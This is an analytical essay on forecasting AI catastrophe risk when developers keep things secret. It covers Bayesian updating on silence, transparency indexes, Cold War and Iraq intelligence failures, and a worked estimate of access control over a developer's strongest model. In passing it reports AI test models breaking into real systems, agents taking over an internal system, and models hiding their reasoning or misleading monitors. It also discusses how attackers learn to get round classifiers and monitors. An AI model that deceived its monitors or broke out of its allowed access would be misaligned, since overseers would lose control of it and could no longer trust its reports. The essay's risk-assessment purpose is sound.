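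In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when disclosure helps security and when secrecy does. The model ranks factors as high or low instead of measuring them. One factor, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), is how much an attacker learns from each attack. If attackers can try repeatedly and learn a lot each time, they will soon discover what the defender is hiding, so secrecy helps little. Secrecy can protect a defence for a long time if they learn almost nothing. For example, it can be useful in surveillance, because the people being watched may get no sign of what the watchers have seen.

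Attackers can learn from a classifier on a public product because they see whether it blocks each request. Secrecy about the classifier delays them, but probably not for long. A developer can also slow them down by banning their accounts. An internal agent may get no such feedback from a monitoring system that silently records what it does, and a published description of the system could end up in the text that trains later models. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for internal safeguards, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

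Disclosure can also help defenders. After OpenAI announced its break-in, Anthropic checked for one of its own and found one, caused by a fault that also affected Meta and Google. If a company stays silent about a weakness that other developers share, they remain exposed to it.

Much of the conflict between disclosure and security goes away if developers publish how well a safeguard performed but not how it works. Forecasters can learn a good deal from the 91% catch rate that Anthropic published for its supervising model, while attackers learn almost nothing about how to be among the 9% it misses. A description of what the supervisor looks for would help attackers a good deal and forecasters very little.

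Publishing test results can still help attackers. They could use failure rates for each type of attack to choose a method, and comparable rates from every developer to choose a model. A developer can reduce both risks by publishing only an overall rate, or by waiting until it has fixed the weakness. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold a safeguard's design and a fair reason to delay a detailed breakdown of results, but a poor reason never to publish any results.

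Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats these separately from security reasons, because a company may gain from hiding something even when publishing it would make everyone safer.

### How far to update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's safeguards are weak, and that a developer with weak safeguards would stay silent 90% of the time. What silence shows then depends on s, the chance that a developer with strong safeguards would also stay silent. By Bayes' rule,

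**P(weak, given silence) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × s)**

| Chance that a strong developer stays silent (s) | Chance of weak safeguards after silence | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 0% | 100% | 4% |

The bottom row assumes, as in Grossman and Milgrom, that strong developers always disclose. In the top row, strong and weak developers behave alike, so silence is no evidence of which kind a developer is. The last column reflects only the fact that the developer published something checkable, though the content may matter far more.

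A forecaster who raises the estimated risk of catastrophe when a developer says nothing about its safeguards has to lower it when the developer publishes a decent result.

The value of s depends on what the developer is silent about. It could easily be 90% for the design of an internal monitoring system, since a careful developer would keep that secret. For the summary result of a test that the developer is known to have run, 10% would be reasonable if customers or regulators punished silence. At present they mostly don't, and lawyers may advise a company to withhold whatever the law lets it redact, so a value nearer 60% seems more realistic. Silence about test results should therefore usually raise a 30% estimate to around 40%, rather than to the 80% that an s of 10% would give.

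Silence deserves a larger update when a developer has published a result in every previous report and then drops it without explanation. In that case s is low, because a developer with a good result would probably have kept publishing it. Dranove and Jin mention a model in which firms foresee this problem, so a firm with a good score today may decide not to publish it for fear of having to publish a worse one later.

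Several silences can also have a single cause. If two silences were independent, each with s at 60%, the first would raise the estimate from 30% to 39% and the second would raise it to 49%. If one company policy explains both, the second silence adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 39%.

Silence raises the failure probability by fewer percentage points than it raises the chance of weak safeguards. If weak safeguards fail one time in ten and strong ones one time in a thousand, the forecaster's overall failure probability is 3.1% before the silence. It rises to 4.0% if the silence raises the chance of weak safeguards to 39%, and to 8.0% if it raises that chance to 79%. Even proof that the safeguards were weak would raise the failure probability only to 10%, because the original 30% chance of weak safeguards already accounted for most of the 3.1%.

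### What the indexes score

Some organisations grade developers on how much they disclose. The best known of these grades is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The December 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, down significantly from the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Greater secrecy may not explain all of the decline, because the researchers also made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time.

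The indicators cover much more than safeguards, including training data and environmental impact. A post of the same title from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. This is some evidence against unravelling, which would require the market to penalise companies for not disclosing.

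A developer can score high on transparency and still have a high probability of failure. Suppose one developer publishes a careful test in which its monitoring missed 30% of planted sabotage, while another has monitoring that misses 2% but publishes nothing about it. The first developer deserves the higher transparency score, but its monitoring is fifteen times as likely to miss an attempt. Its openness does let a forecaster estimate its failure probability with more confidence.

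Scores also depend on who takes part. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports for the index's 2025 edition, and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's. Yet Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own failures, so a developer that doesn't submit a report to the index isn't necessarily silent about its safeguards.

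The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to what a forecaster needs, because its reviewers grade companies' safety practices and not just their openness. But the reviewers rely largely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a low grade can mean poor safeguards or poor disclosure. A forecaster who lowers an estimate of a company's safeguards because of its silence, and again because of its low grade, may be counting the same silence twice.

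Any index can also change what companies work on. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that hospital report cards led some providers to avoid the sickest patients. They also cite a theoretical result that firms may improve the qualities they must disclose while neglecting others. A developer that wants a better score could similarly publish more documents without strengthening its safeguards.

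Individual indicators are more useful to a forecaster than the total because they show how many developers are silent on a given item. Silence can't raise the chance of weak safeguards above the original chance divided by the share of developers that are silent. Suppose 10 of 13 developers publish nothing on an item, and a forecaster thinks 30% of the 13 have weak safeguards. The chance for any one silent developer then can't exceed 0.3 ÷ (10/13), or 39%, unless other evidence distinguishes it from the other nine.

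## How intelligence analysts judge what is deliberately hidden

Intelligence analysts have spent decades estimating things that foreign governments hide on purpose and sometimes lie about. The United States has declassified the reasoning behind some of their worst mistakes. Two of those mistakes went in opposite directions. In 1962 analysts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when it was already doing so. In 2002 they were confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators later found no significant stockpiles.

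### Cuba, September 1962

On 19 September 1962 the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate about the weapons the Soviet Union was sending to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. Analysts also considered whether Moscow might install ballistic missiles that could reach American cities. They thought the missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but that installing them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything Moscow had tried before. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on the island.

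Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board that drafted the estimate, admitted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that it was wrong but defended the reasoning. His staff had no direct evidence of missiles. Observers in Cuba sent in more than a thousand reports in the six months to 14 October, and the CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have referred to them. None of the eight had arrived by 19 September, so the analysts reasoned from Soviet habits. Moscow had been cautious in earlier crises, and it presumably knew that Americans were outraged at having a communist government in Cuba. Kent wrote that the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

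Nobody seems to have tested the assumption behind "presumably". Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, points out that the analysts took for granted that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Castro. They also seem to have overlooked the possibility that Khrushchev expected the missiles, once ready to fire, to deter the United States from doing anything about them. Smith accepts that questioning the assumption might not have changed the analysts' view of Khrushchev, but it could have led them to tell the president that their conclusion depended on it.

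Kent argued that an analyst who lists everything an enemy might do, without choosing, gives a planner nothing to work with, and that one who always predicts the worst will either lose the audience or frighten it into a bad decision. Both criticisms are fair, but stating a probability would have avoided both problems. The estimate's conclusions gave no numerical probability for the missiles. Kent recalled the wording as "highly unlikely", which one reader might take to mean 2% and another 20%. A 20% chance would have given the president good reason to order more photographs that week.

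Kent also doubted that the later reports would have justified much of a revision before 14 October. His board reopened an estimate only when firm new evidence pointed to a significant departure from it. That rule is sensible when readers mostly want to know whether something is more likely than not, but it works badly for catastrophes, because a rise from 2% to 10% leaves the event unlikely but makes the risk five times as high.

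John McCone, the CIA's director, did suspect missiles. On 16 September he cabled from his honeymoon that they "could not be detected by us if Cuban defenses deny overflight", according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*. Officials had cut back U-2 flights over the island because they were worried about the new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. Heitchue (2022) notes that the Soviets did not try to hide the sites from above, so a flight over the right place at the right time would have found them. McCone saw that, with so few flights, the lack of photographs was weak evidence that there were no missiles.

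### Iraq, October 2002

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and predicted that Iraq would have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. It acknowledged lacking specific information on many key aspects of these programmes, and explained that Iraq was good at hiding them. It also listed "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs" among its high-confidence judgements, although a search that found nothing could not have counted against that judgement.

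A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq accepts that the original hypothesis was reasonable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. But over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said it wanted some high-strength aluminium tubes for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story" for uranium enrichment. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as tubes Iraq had declared as rocket parts in 1996.

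The analysts were partly reacting to an earlier mistake, when they had found missing evidence too reassuring. In November 1990 they had detected no coordinated nuclear programme in Iraq and concluded that the country was unlikely to have a weapon before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that the programme was far bigger than any intelligence service had thought. By 2002 they gave missing evidence almost no weight.

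In 2002, analysts assumed, without testing the idea, that Saddam Hussein would obstruct inspectors only if he had weapons to hide. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) describes other reasons that came out after the war. Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he had weapons. He also feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and kill him. His scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid of his anger. Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed all this before the war.

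The commission thinks the analysts could have come much closer to the truth, while Jervis argues that even with perfect methods they should have concluded that Iraq probably had active programmes, though with much less certainty. Jervis is probably right about October 2002, but evidence for lowering the estimate was already accumulating. Iraq did not seem to be buying any centrifuge parts except the tubes, and nobody had seen the safety precautions that the supposed mobile germ-weapon laboratories would have needed.

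Early in 2003, Saddam finally cooperated with the inspectors, and they found no weapons programmes. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, asks why neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered their estimates in the last month before the war. He suspects that American intelligence officers had realised the war would happen whatever they wrote.

### What missing evidence is worth

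Failing to find something counts against its existence only as far as the search would have found it had it existed. Let P be the probability that the thing exists before anyone looks, and d the chance that a search would find it if it does. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

**P(1 − d) / (P(1 − d) + 1 − P)**

| Chance that the search would have found it (d) | Probability after finding nothing, starting from 50% |
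|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

In Cuba, the chance of detection, d, was low. If the analysts had started with a 10% estimate that Soviet missiles were there, and had a one in ten chance of seeing evidence of any such missiles by 19 September, finding none should have lowered their estimate only to about 9%. Nearly all the reassurance they offered came from their beliefs about Khrushchev.

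Suppose analysts had started out 80% confident that Iraq had weapons programmes, and that their searches up to October 2002 had a 30% chance of turning up solid evidence if the programmes existed. Finding none should have lowered their estimate to 74%. If the inspections of early 2003 had a 60% chance of turning up such evidence and also found none, the estimate should have fallen to 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an analyst could reasonably have suspected Iraq in the autumn and been close to undecided by March.

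Good concealment lowers d, the chance that a search would find a hidden thing if it existed, so an empty search is weaker evidence that nothing is there. But concealment can't turn an empty search into evidence that the thing exists, so an analyst who becomes more certain of it after finding nothing has usually made a mistake.

The exception is when an innocent party would normally have produced proof of innocence. Iraq could not account for all of its old stockpiles, and a government that had destroyed them might have been able to. Suppose the records would be missing 90% of the time if Iraq had kept the weapons and 30% of the time if it had destroyed them. Missing records should then raise the estimated probability that Iraq kept the weapons from 50% to 75%. But Saddam's officials were frightened and disorganised, so the records might well be missing 70% of the time even if Iraq had destroyed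 the weapons. In that case the estimate should rise only to 56%.

Forecasters can treat a developer's assurances in the same way. If a company reports that it found no unauthorised use of a model, it helps to ask what share of such cases its logs would have shown. If the logs would have shown only one in ten, the assurance is nearly worthless even if the company is honest.

### Words for probabilities

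In 1951 Sherman Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In his essay "Words of Estimative Probability", which appears in the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, he proposed fixing "almost certain" at about 93%, "probable" at about 75% and "almost certainly not" at about 7%.

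US agencies now use the scale in ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

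The scale is of little use for most forecasts of catastrophe. The pessimist's yearly risk of 2% falls in the lowest band, and the optimist's 0.02% is below it. The median expert gives a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 and a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, and both are also below the lowest band. The government's standard for accidental nuclear detonations, one in a million a year, is ten thousand times lower than the bottom of the scale. An analyst who called all of these "almost no chance" would hide the hundredfold difference between the optimist and the pessimist.

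The right verbal label for a risk also depends on the period it covers. A steady risk of 2% a year is "almost no chance" for next year but "very unlikely" over a decade, when it adds up to about 18%. For rare events, a forecaster should write odds such as 1 in 300 and always state the period they cover.

### Likelihood and confidence

Analytic confidence describes how well supported a probability is, not how likely the event is. According to the National Intelligence University, the Iraq analysts gave confidence levels without explaining them. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to give the basis for their confidence levels. The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them, as they easily could in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

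Barack Obama faced this problem in spring 2011, when the CIA thought it might have found Osama bin Laden in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects accounts of what his advisers told him. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%, and the CIA's Michael Morell put it at 60%. Most estimates were near 80%, but a few were 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

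Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range always implies a single number. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, a decision maker should average them, which gives 69%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" told to argue against the evidence, so it arguably deserved less weight and the average should have been higher. They think Obama gave the low estimates too much weight. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this, and interprets Obama as saying that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was there, but one case can't show which estimate was best.

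Averaging analysts' estimates works only when the analysts have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of large unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%.

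Friedman and Zeckhauser's most useful proposal is to define confidence by how far new information could move an estimate. Someone might give a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads and a 50% chance that a developer's monitoring was running last week. No research will change the first estimate before the toss, but a single log file could move the second close to 0 or 100%. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to act now or wait to learn more.

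### Structured methods and the tests of them

Analysts have developed routines to catch errors like those over Cuba and Iraq. In a key-assumptions check, they list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask why they believe each item and what would follow if it were false. For Cuba, the list would have included the assumption that Moscow knew how Washington would react.

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised a slower method, analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every plausible explanation and all the important evidence, including evidence that should exist but doesn't. They mark how well each item fits each explanation, ignore items that fit all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Here is how that might have looked for Iraq's aluminium tubes, with facts from the State Department's dissenters, the commission and Jervis.

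| Evidence | If the tubes were for enriching uranium | If they were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought through intermediaries | Expected | Expected, since UN rules banned imports for ordinary weapons too |
| The tubes matched rocket parts Iraq had declared | Surprising | Expected |
| Iraq took unusually little care to keep the purchases secret | Surprising | Expected |
| The specifications were very precise | Expected | Surprising |

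Many analysts treated the intermediaries as evidence of a nuclear programme, though intermediaries were equally consistent with a rocket programme. Overall, the table correctly favours rockets. The last row wrongly favours a nuclear programme because Iraqi engineers were compensating for faults elsewhere in the rocket programme. Outsiders learned this only after the war.

The method has a clear theoretical weakness, which is that it counts contradictions without weighing them properly and ignores how likely each explanation was to begin with. Its record in experiments is also poor. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate.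 In a study of 50 analysts by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), those trained in the method skipped some of its steps when working through a task, and the evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favourite hypothesis was mixed.

Simple arithmetic did much better. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the error fell by 61%. The tasks were artificial and supplied the hypotheses, so they can't show whether the method helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which was the main difficulty in Iraq.

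Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted such methods on the word of respected insiders without testing them, and that some may make analysis worse. The standards for grading finished reports have had some testing. In *Better Together*, 15 raters scored 64 reports against criteria from the directive. Individual raters were unreliable, but average scores from groups of at least three had good reliability. Groups can therefore apply the criteria consistently, but the study doesn't show that reports with higher scores are more likely to be right.

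Analysts' forecasts have done better than the methods. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts against what happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. They were also very well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities closely matched how often the events occurred. Their main fault was too little confidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they predicted.

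This is encouraging about ordinary political forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about hidden facts, because researchers can only score a forecast if they eventually learn the answer. A sample of that size also couldn't show whether analysts can tell a risk of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

### Is a developer's strongest model under control?

These methods can be applied to the question of whether Anthropic's strongest internal model was under effective access control from September to November 2026. Control counts as effective if no person or AI agent used the model, its weights or its tools outside their written permissions for more than 24 hours before Anthropic stopped them. Theft by a state would count as a failure, although Anthropic has said that its security controls are not meant to stop the most capable attackers.

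There are three possibilities: the controls worked, Anthropic missed a lapse, or Anthropic knew about a lapse and let it continue, for instance because fixing it would have slowed research.

Anthropic's record is the best place to start. From May 2025 to April 2026, its contractors used models without the biological-weapons classifiers, and from January to July 2026, it did not notice that its test models had broken into real systems. So in nearly every month from May 2025 to July 2026, the company had a lapse it didn't know about. But neither lapse clearly involved its strongest model, and Anthropic has since tightened its procedures. Reasonable initial probabilities might be 30% that the controls are working, 55% that there is an unnoticed lapse, and 15% that there is a tolerated one.

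The other percentages in the table are also judgements. Each of the three middle rows gives the chance of seeing a piece of evidence under each explanation.

| | Controls worked | Unnoticed lapse | Tolerated lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Anthropic announces limits on employees' use of one model | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Nobody reports unauthorised use of the strongest model | 100% | 90% | 90% |
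| Anthropic searches 481 million records and finds no new serious break-ins | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Final probability | 40% | 47% | 13% |

To get the last row, multiply down each column and divide by the total of the three products.

None of this evidence distinguishes well between the explanations. A company with good controls might limit employees' access, but so might one that had just discovered a problem. The lack of public reports is weak evidence because Anthropic's January break-in took about eight months to become public. The search of old records looked for attacks on outsiders and mostly covered an earlier period. An analyst using Heuer's method would mark every item as consistent with all three explanations and leave the question open.

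A key-assumptions check shows that the estimate is fragile because it assumes that lapses on contractor platforms and in tests are a fair guide to how Anthropic protects its best model. A forecaster who rejects that assumption and starts from 60%, 30% and 10% ends at 70% for working controls, so the starting probabilities matter more than all the later evidence.

The Cuba and Iraq cases also suggest that forecasters shouldn't assume a company will be careful with its most valuable model. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. Nor should forecasters assume that Anthropic's redactions hide a failure, because the company also redacts for commercial and security reasons.

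In the form that the directive requires, the judgement might read:

> It is unlikely (about 40%) that Anthropic's strongest internal model was under effective access control throughout September to November 2026. If it was not, the most likely reason is a lapse that Anthropic has not noticed. We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies on past lapses and public statements, and we have no direct evidence of who or what can use the model.

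The number is necessary because "unlikely" would also cover 21%.

A secret test could have changed the estimate substantially. Outside evaluators could have planted a series of unauthorised uses during those months and counted how many Anthropic stopped within a day. If working controls would pass this test 90% of the time, controls with an unnoticed lapse 30% and controls with a tolerated lapse 20%, a pass would raise the probability that the controls were working from 40% to about 68%, and a failure would lower it to about 8%. Another three months without a public report would raise it from 40% to only about 43%.

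## Whether access to secret information improves a forecast

Secret information doesn't always improve a forecast much, though a forecaster who has seen a developer's private test results should do better than one who hasn't. The best direct test was in the early 2010s, when the US intelligence agencies put the same questions to members of the public and to their own analysts.

### Public forecasters against intelligence analysts

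IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, wanted better ways to predict world politics. According to Good Authority, a political science site, it funded a forecasting tournament that lasted several years and chose five university and industry groups to compete. In one group, the Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers estimated probabilities without access to classified material. The most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters. Meanwhile, analysts with security clearances traded on a classified prediction market, where the price of a bet served as their collective probability estimate. A typical question was whether a leader would lose office or a country would test a missile by a given date.

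Goldstein and colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 34.7% lower than the analysts' market. A fairly small change in probabilities can lower the score by that much. Someone who always gives 70% to whatever turns out to happen has a Brier score of 0.09, and to score 34.7% lower they would need to give it about 76%.

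In popular accounts, this became the claim that superforecasters beat analysts with classified information by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb, criticised that claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), mainly because the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The project's algorithm took recent forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the average away from 50%. The analysts relied on a market with little trading, and such markets are slow to correct a bad price. The project also ran its own market, which did only slightly better than the analysts' market. In later discussion, Yagudin guessed that the true difference between the groups might be zero. The winning forecasts also came partly from ordinary volunteers, thousands of whom took part alongside a few dozen superforecasters.

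The comparison can't isolate the effect of secret information, because the two groups also differed in skill and in how they combined their answers. But it suggests that on questions like these, any advantage from classified material was small enough for those other differences to offset it.

### Questions that a private record can settle

This result may not carry over to AI safeguards. Newspapers cover elections and treaty talks in great detail, and secret information often only shifts the odds, because even the leader may not have decided whether to resign. Suppose public information puts an event at 20%, and a secret report is equally likely to move that to 15% or 25%. On average, reading the report would improve the Brier score by less than 2%, from 0.16 to 0.1575.

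A log file can nearly settle whether a developer's monitoring was running last week. An outsider who forecasts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Someone who has read the log, and is 99% sure and right 99% of the time, averages about 0.01, which is 96% lower.

For most questions about AI catastrophes, secret information helps with only part of the forecast. A developer's private tests help to estimate p, the chance that the safeguards fail, much more than c, the chance that a catastrophe follows.

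Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how access can change a reader's estimate. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

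### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR reviewed two parts of the August report on quite different terms.

| | Misalignment (October) | Automated AI research (November) |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could veto publication or redact anything | Could redact non-public information |
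| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Conclusion | Risk probably low | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

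The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the public version, Anthropic admits that its monitoring has gaps but withholds the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and later models' training data. That is a good security reason, but without those details, outsiders were too optimistic about the monitoring.

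The November reviewers had much better access. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was less reassuring than Anthropic's own account. However, the two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show whether better access generally makes reviewers more worried.

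More access also meant more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes the redactions to Anthropic's concern that the removed information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it could not discuss. Even people who had seen that evidence, including Anthropic's researchers, remained quite unsure what it meant. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it would not have brought outside forecasters to agreement.

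Outside review can also lead a developer to discover incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company found the transcripts containing its fourth break-in while gathering material to share with METR.

### Updating on a verdict without the evidence

An outsider should give METR's agreement more weight if METR would rarely have agreed had Anthropic been wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts out 70% sure that Anthropic's "low" rating is right and thinks METR would agree 90% of the time if it is.

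| Chance that METR would agree with a wrong rating | Chance that the rating is right, after METR agrees |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 72% |

The October review probably belongs in the lower half of this table. The reviewers worked from a single report, so they were unlikely to catch anything Anthropic had overlooked. A similar review of the February report would have missed the contractor platforms, because Anthropic had not considered them.

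Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The lack of authority hardly matters to a forecaster, who needs an honest assessment from METR rather than a veto. The social ties matter more, because people tend to give their friends the benefit of the doubt.

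Still, METR doesn't always agree with Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February report. The reviewers had seen five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. For the October review, a 60% chance that METR would agree with a wrong rating seems reasonable, and METR's agreement would then raise the forecaster's confidence from 70% to 78%.

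Forecasters should update more on METR's comment about the monitoring than on its overall verdict. The reviewers had seen both the public and the private evidence, and they reported which way the private evidence pointed. Anthropic could have vetoed the comment and didn't, so the comment is unlikely to be badly unfair. An outsider who had estimated from public documents that the monitoring misses 20% of serious cases might raise that estimate to 30%, although the size of the increase is a guess.

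A low-risk verdict that relies on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe also goes out of date quickly, because it gives almost no reassurance about a stronger model. If strong safeguards had kept the risk low in July, a somewhat more capable model might be about as safe. A forecaster writing in December should not apply METR's "low" to models that Anthropic has trained since July.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's claims the way an auditor checks accounts. Opaque verdicts are also hard to combine with other evidence. A forecaster who has already raised their risk estimate because of the contractor platforms can't tell whether METR did the same,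 and may count the lapse twice.

### Employees' warnings about unreleased models

Employees also have private information, but they don't follow a reviewer's procedure. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These people said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. They described the models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading account of it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

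OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also cited delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that employees have these fears. This is weak confirmation, since companies often avoid arguing with anonymous sources.

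Outsiders can check the claim about the models' power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The claim about control is harder to check. The break-ins of 2026 are consistent with it, but the developers had turned safeguards off for those tests, and Mills doesn't say whether the same was true of the tests the sources described. Keeping a model internal also doesn't show that it is dangerous. Anthropic told Axios in August that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

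People who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who are content. Suppose the two companies employ 8,000 people in total (an invented figure). If 2% were alarmed, that would be 160 people, enough for a good reporter to find two dozen. The number of sources therefore shows that the fears exist, but not how common they are. In September Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This would matter if senior staff are more worried because they have seen more, but many safety researchers were worried about AI long before they joined these companies. Asking all staff the same question would remove much of the bias in who talks to reporters, and so might Abaluck's proposal for forecasts made inside developers.

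Most employees also see only part of the picture. Anthropic's first official search for break-ins missed one, and an individual researcher sees far less than that search covered. Several sources may describe the same few test results or repeat what a colleague told them. If the errors of 24 sources have a correlation of 0.5 (also an invented figure), they are equivalent to about two independent sources under the formula for correlated judges.

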